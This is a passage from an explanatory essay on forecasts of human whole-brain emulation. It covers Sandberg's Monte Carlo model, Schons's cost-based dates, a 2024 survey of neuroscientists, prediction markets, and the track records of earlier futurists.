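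Zhang's team also has a different goal from the 2008 roadmap's. They want to build a "digital twin" of a living person, which doctors could use to predict disease or test treatments. They propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the person's whole brain. The twin would match the person's large-scale anatomy, but most of its synapses would be based on typical human brains. If memories depend on individual synapses, as most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 believed, the twin would not contain that person's memories.

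The two goals conflict most over updating. An emulation made from a preserved brain would get the lowest possible grade on updating, because nobody could scan the original again. The lack of new scans would matter much less if the model had the right update rules, since it could then change through its own experience.

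## Dated forecasts and how they were made

Forecasts for the first human emulation range from the 2030s to the twenty-second century. The most explicit comes from a computer model that Sandberg published in 2014, six years after he co-wrote the roadmap. Other forecasters have relied on cost trends, surveys or betting markets, and a few of their predictions are already old enough to check.

### How Sandberg turned the roadmap into dates

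Sandberg assumed that emulation needs four things: enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. He didn't know when any of these would be ready, so he gave each uncertain quantity a range of values. He then used a Monte Carlo model, a program that picked values at random from these ranges and calculated the arrival date, 100,000 times.

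| Input | Sandberg's assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Most likely a detailed electrical model, give or take about one level of the roadmap's ladder |
| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Price of computing | Curves that follow past data and eventually level off |
| Start of serious research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Time to develop scanning | Mean of 10 years, standard deviation of 10 |
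| Time to solve interpretation | Standard deviation of 30 years |

The first three inputs determine when the hardware is ready. Scanning and interpretation share a start date but take different amounts of time. As with Hanson's three technologies, the slowest part sets the date:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>start</sub> + scanning time, T<sub>start</sub> + interpretation time)

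An emulation arrived before 2040 in only 2.4% of the successful runs, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of these runs, interpretation in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If we count those runs as failures, the model's chance of an emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%. That figure also assumes that researchers can eventually solve the interpretation problem. If we give that a 70% chance, the 40% falls to 28%. Sandberg didn't put a number on that chance, and he warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate.

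He also projected computing power in two other ways. One used an older dataset compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. The other assumed exponential growth with no ceiling.

| | Main version | Nordhaus's data | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Runs in which hardware is never good enough | 20% | 51% | None |
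| Hardware last, among successful runs | 56% | 32% | Most |
| Interpretation last, among successful runs | 35% | 51% | Few |

Using Nordhaus's data makes the median date five years earlier but failure much more common. Once we count the failures, the chance of an emulation by 2059 is about 25%, compared with roughly 31% in the main version.

The exponential version gives a later date because it follows the long-run trend in computing and largely misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for Nordhaus's data, but the exponential curve moves the median by 51 years with the same assumptions about brains.

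Some of the curves in the main version also reach absurd values. On the median curve, one dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations per second, enough to run 77,000 electrical models of a human brain. At the top of the 90% range, it buys 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. Sandberg cites a physical estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, so one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such a computer.

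### One run by hand

Suppose the program picks a computing budget of $100 million and an electrical model, which needs 10²² operations per second by the roadmap's estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace Sandberg's curves with the roadmap's slower price trend. On that trend, a $1 million machine reaches this speed in 2068.

1. The budget is two tenfold steps above $1 million, and each step saves 6.4 years. The hardware is ready in about 2055.
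2. Serious research starts in 2029, the middle of the 30-year window.
3. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2041.
4. Interpretation takes 30 years and is ready in 2059.

The emulation would arrive in 2059. With only $1 million for computers, the project would have to wait until 2068. Raising that budget above $100 million would not bring the date forward, because the neuroscientists would still need until 2059.

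### Inputs that look wrong in 2026

Sandberg's start date now looks too early. He meant the date when researchers move from small exploratory scans to industrial work on whole brains, and by 2026 this had hardly begun even for mice. According to Schons, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If every start year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely at first, the average was 2029. Ruling out the years before 2026 moves the average to 2035, which would delay the emulation in the worked example to 2065.

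Sandberg was probably also too optimistic about scanning. He compared it to the Human Genome Project and expected it to take about a decade, but he didn't include a budget for it. Imaging a human brain with existing electron microscopes would cost $100 billion, a hundred times the largest computer budget in any run of his model. He acknowledged that a better model would include the cost of scanning. Including it would surely make scanning the last technology to arrive in more than 8% of runs.

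Hardware looks like less of an obstacle than it did. The newer estimate of the computing power needed for an electrical model is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's. On the slower trend, that brings the hardware forward by 18 years, from 2055 to 2037 in the worked example, though slower growth in computing since 2008 cancels part of the gain. Electricity could also be a constraint. Sandberg left out its cost, although in some of his runs the first emulation uses more power than the whole world was generating.

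If hardware is less often the last requirement to be met, the date depends more on interpretation, which was already Sandberg's least certain input. He gave it a wide spread because progress depends on funding, luck and whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the problem. Sandberg thought forecasters could not rely on the usual method of looking at how long similar projects had taken, because "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". Researchers will know which past projects resemble this one only after they have learned a good deal about how to solve the problem.

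Sandberg called his model "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines guesses, in this case his own. The median of 2064 follows from those guesses, so it is not independent evidence for them. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how far the date moves.

### Schons's dates and budgets

Schons based his forecast on conversations with experts and trends in technology. In 2023 he found the idea of brain emulation absurd. By 2026 he thought people reading his essay could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer.

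| Target | Optimistic date | Approximate cost | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, fish larva or similar | 2029–2034 | $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion | 10 years and ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years and ten times the cost |

For his mouse and human dates, Schons assumes that someone first succeeds with a small brain. With the full delay, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so his late-2040s date does not apply to copying a particular person.

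The budgets require the cost per neuron to fall quickly. A $1 billion mouse emulation would cost about $14 per neuron. If the human emulation costs $30 billion, it would cost 35 cents per neuron, a fortieth as much. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold in the roughly 40 years since the first worm connectome. At that rate, a further fortyfold fall would take nearly 30 years. If a mouse emulation arrived in 2035, a human one would follow in the early 2060s, later than Schons's optimistic date but well within his range.

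Costs could fall faster than that if automated proofreading works well. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. But simply multiplying that cost by a thousand for a human brain gives $100 billion, which is more than Schons's optimistic budget for the entire human emulation.

Expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and the proofreading software changed Schons's mind, and all three make mapping cheaper. Builders would still have to infer the activity of most neurons from structure and molecules in dead tissue. Schons's date for a human emulation depends on this method, which may not work. He calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests spending tens of millions of dollars on successively larger studies to find out what data it needs.

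### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for dates in their 2024 survey of 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people whose work appeared in the programme of a computational neuroscience conference. About 230 finished the questionnaire. They gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

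| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical neuroscientist in the survey gave only a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, a date later than both Sandberg's median and Schons's optimistic date. However, Sandberg's median assumes that emulation will succeed, while the neuroscientists could answer "Never". Only 10.3% of them gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

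The later dates are less precise than they look. Participants had to choose from a list of years that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Someone who expected an emulation in 2112 would have had to round to 2125.

Enthusiasts for uploading probably didn't distort the results much, because the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory. A bigger problem is that participants may have interpreted "emulation" differently. The survey defined it as a digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from the biological brain it copies, but some participants commented that the term was unclear. An emulation in this sense is also harder to achieve than Schons's generic human brain.

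Surveys about AI show how much definitions can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey only a year earlier had put the first date at 2060. Nobody has repeated the emulation survey, so we don't know how stable its answers are.

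### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The range ran from January 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters were about as uncertain as the neuroscientists, but their central date was half a century earlier.

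Metaculus forecasters think AI will almost certainly come before emulation. On *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance at 1%. Forecasters on the site also gave a 1% chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind by five years after AGI arrives (will_aldred, 2024). According to the memo with a schedule for emulation after AGI, one or two years could be enough. Both can be right if the first AGI is much weaker than the superintelligence in the memo, or if hardly anyone pays for an emulation. Otherwise, either the memo is far too optimistic or the forecasters are far too pessimistic.

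On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?* stood at 10%, about four times Sandberg's figure for the same deadline. Its target was also stricter than Sandberg's, because the upload had to preserve the person's memory and personality. But very few people had traded on it, so the price is weak evidence.

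A busier market, *Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035*, gave a 34% chance that someone would scan a preserved human brain and record at least 90% of its synapses. That seems much too high unless AI transforms the work within a few years, since even the mouse brain is still unmapped.

The table compares the main forecasts for people, including two that depend heavily on AI.

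| Forecast | Target | Date | Method | Is advanced AI assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Human brain in real time | 2064, if ever | Random draws from his own guesses | No |
| Schons | Generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Expert conversations and cost trends | Only recent progress |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human brain with indistinguishable behaviour | 2125 | Survey of neuroscientists | Left to participants |
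| Metaculus | Whole human brain | 2073 | Combined forecasts of volunteers | Left to forecasters |
| Manifold market | Human brain with memory and personality | 10% chance before 2040 | Play-money bets | Left to traders |
| Dalrymple's plan | Human upload, probably unable to learn | Before 2040 | Research plan with unlimited funding | AI as a research tool |
| The 2026 memo | Human brain | 2030s or 2040s | Schedule of physical steps after AGI | Yes |

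The memo and the survey differ by about 80 years, perhaps mainly because most of the neuroscientists were imagining people doing the research.

### Predictions that have come due

Forecasters may be biased toward predicting that uploading will arrive just in time to save them. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, who had collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to Brooks, the dates matched in every case. He doesn't list the forecasters, so we can't check the claim. Sandberg is an exception, since he will turn 70 in 2042, more than 20 years before the median date in his model.

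In 1993, the year after he published *Nanosystems*, Drexler predicted in *Wired* that electronic devices would shrink to the size of molecules by around 2015. A million supercomputers of the day could then fit in a pocket (the prediction is recorded in Elon University's collection of early predictions). He based the date on trends in miniaturisation, and added that detailed studies already showed how such devices could work and be made. But a smartphone in 2015 was only about as fast as one supercomputer from 1993. Even if the studies were right about what was possible, they didn't guarantee that the trend would continue.

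Drexler reportedly made bolder forecasts in 1995. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, introduces a retrospective on the predictions of seven members of an online group of technology enthusiasts, including Drexler and Szabo. A later critic judged Drexler's predictions the least accurate of the seven. Drexler is said to have expected that by 2026 we would have complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

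None of this had happened by December 2026. The account is second-hand and may be inaccurate, since moving much of the economy to other stars in 31 years would require travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Drexler turned 70 in 2025, so if the account is right about uploading, his date fits Maes's pattern. One of his defenders argued that if most of these things arrived in the next 30 years, he would have been wrong by only a factor of two. That would be respectable for a vision of the future, but it would not have helped anyone who had planned around 2026.

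The dates of two other early forecasts have not yet passed. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, written in about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that the minds inside computers might be our own "within 30 years". In a mailing-list post, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (1999) repeated an estimate that uploading one person would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and arrive in 2040 if progress continued at its current rate.

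Yudkowsky's figures are surprisingly close to Schons's. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, which is near Schons's budget for a human emulation, and Schons's optimistic date is less than ten years after Yudkowsky's date of 2040. The estimated wait fell from 41 years in 1999 to a little over 20 in 2026, so these forecasts have not always put emulation the same distance away, although both dates could still be wrong.

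### How futurists have scored

*Futurism's Track Record* says that futurists have been good at judging what will become feasible but "often too optimistic about timelines". This is its author's impression from tracking down many old predictions, not a systematic count, but it fits Hanson's complaint about Drexler's timing.

Dan Luu scored old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most were too vague or too far ahead to judge. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with 86%, from a count of 115 correct predictions and 12 nearly correct ones out of 147. Luu got his 7% from the list of predictions that one of those admirers had cited, so a track record can depend heavily on who scores it.

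Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on his habit of assuming that exponential growth will continue and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in America and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had postponed the date by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

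This is a reason to be cautious about any emulation forecast based on a growth curve, including the roadmap's dates for computers. Sandberg was more careful, since his main curves eventually level off and he also published results for other curves.

Errors about biology matter even more for emulation, which needs progress in biology, hardware and software. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, had graded an earlier set and thought he mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology. The commenter found his software predictions much better, though some came true years late.

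The more accurate forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time, and Microsoft's early leaders had a very accurate picture of which technologies would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. But Luu chose these examples from memory, so they are weaker evidence than the futurists' scores. Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists know their subject, which is a reason to take them more seriously than Kurzweil, but they have no earlier emulation forecasts to learn from.

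Experts can also be far too confident about distant dates. Open Philanthropy looked at 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. If Kahn and Wiener really expected 90% to 95% of them to come true, they did very badly. Open Philanthropy found it hard to believe they were that confident, because many of the forecasts were so radical and specific. But it found no sign that they had practised matching their confidence to their results, which is probably harder for distant events than for ones a few years away.

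We can't yet tell whether emulation forecasters are any better at this. Schons's date for a fly or fish larva is the first we will be able to check, between 2029 and 2034. The neuroscientists' dates for the worm come later, and the typical participant was 90% confident of an emulation by 2055.
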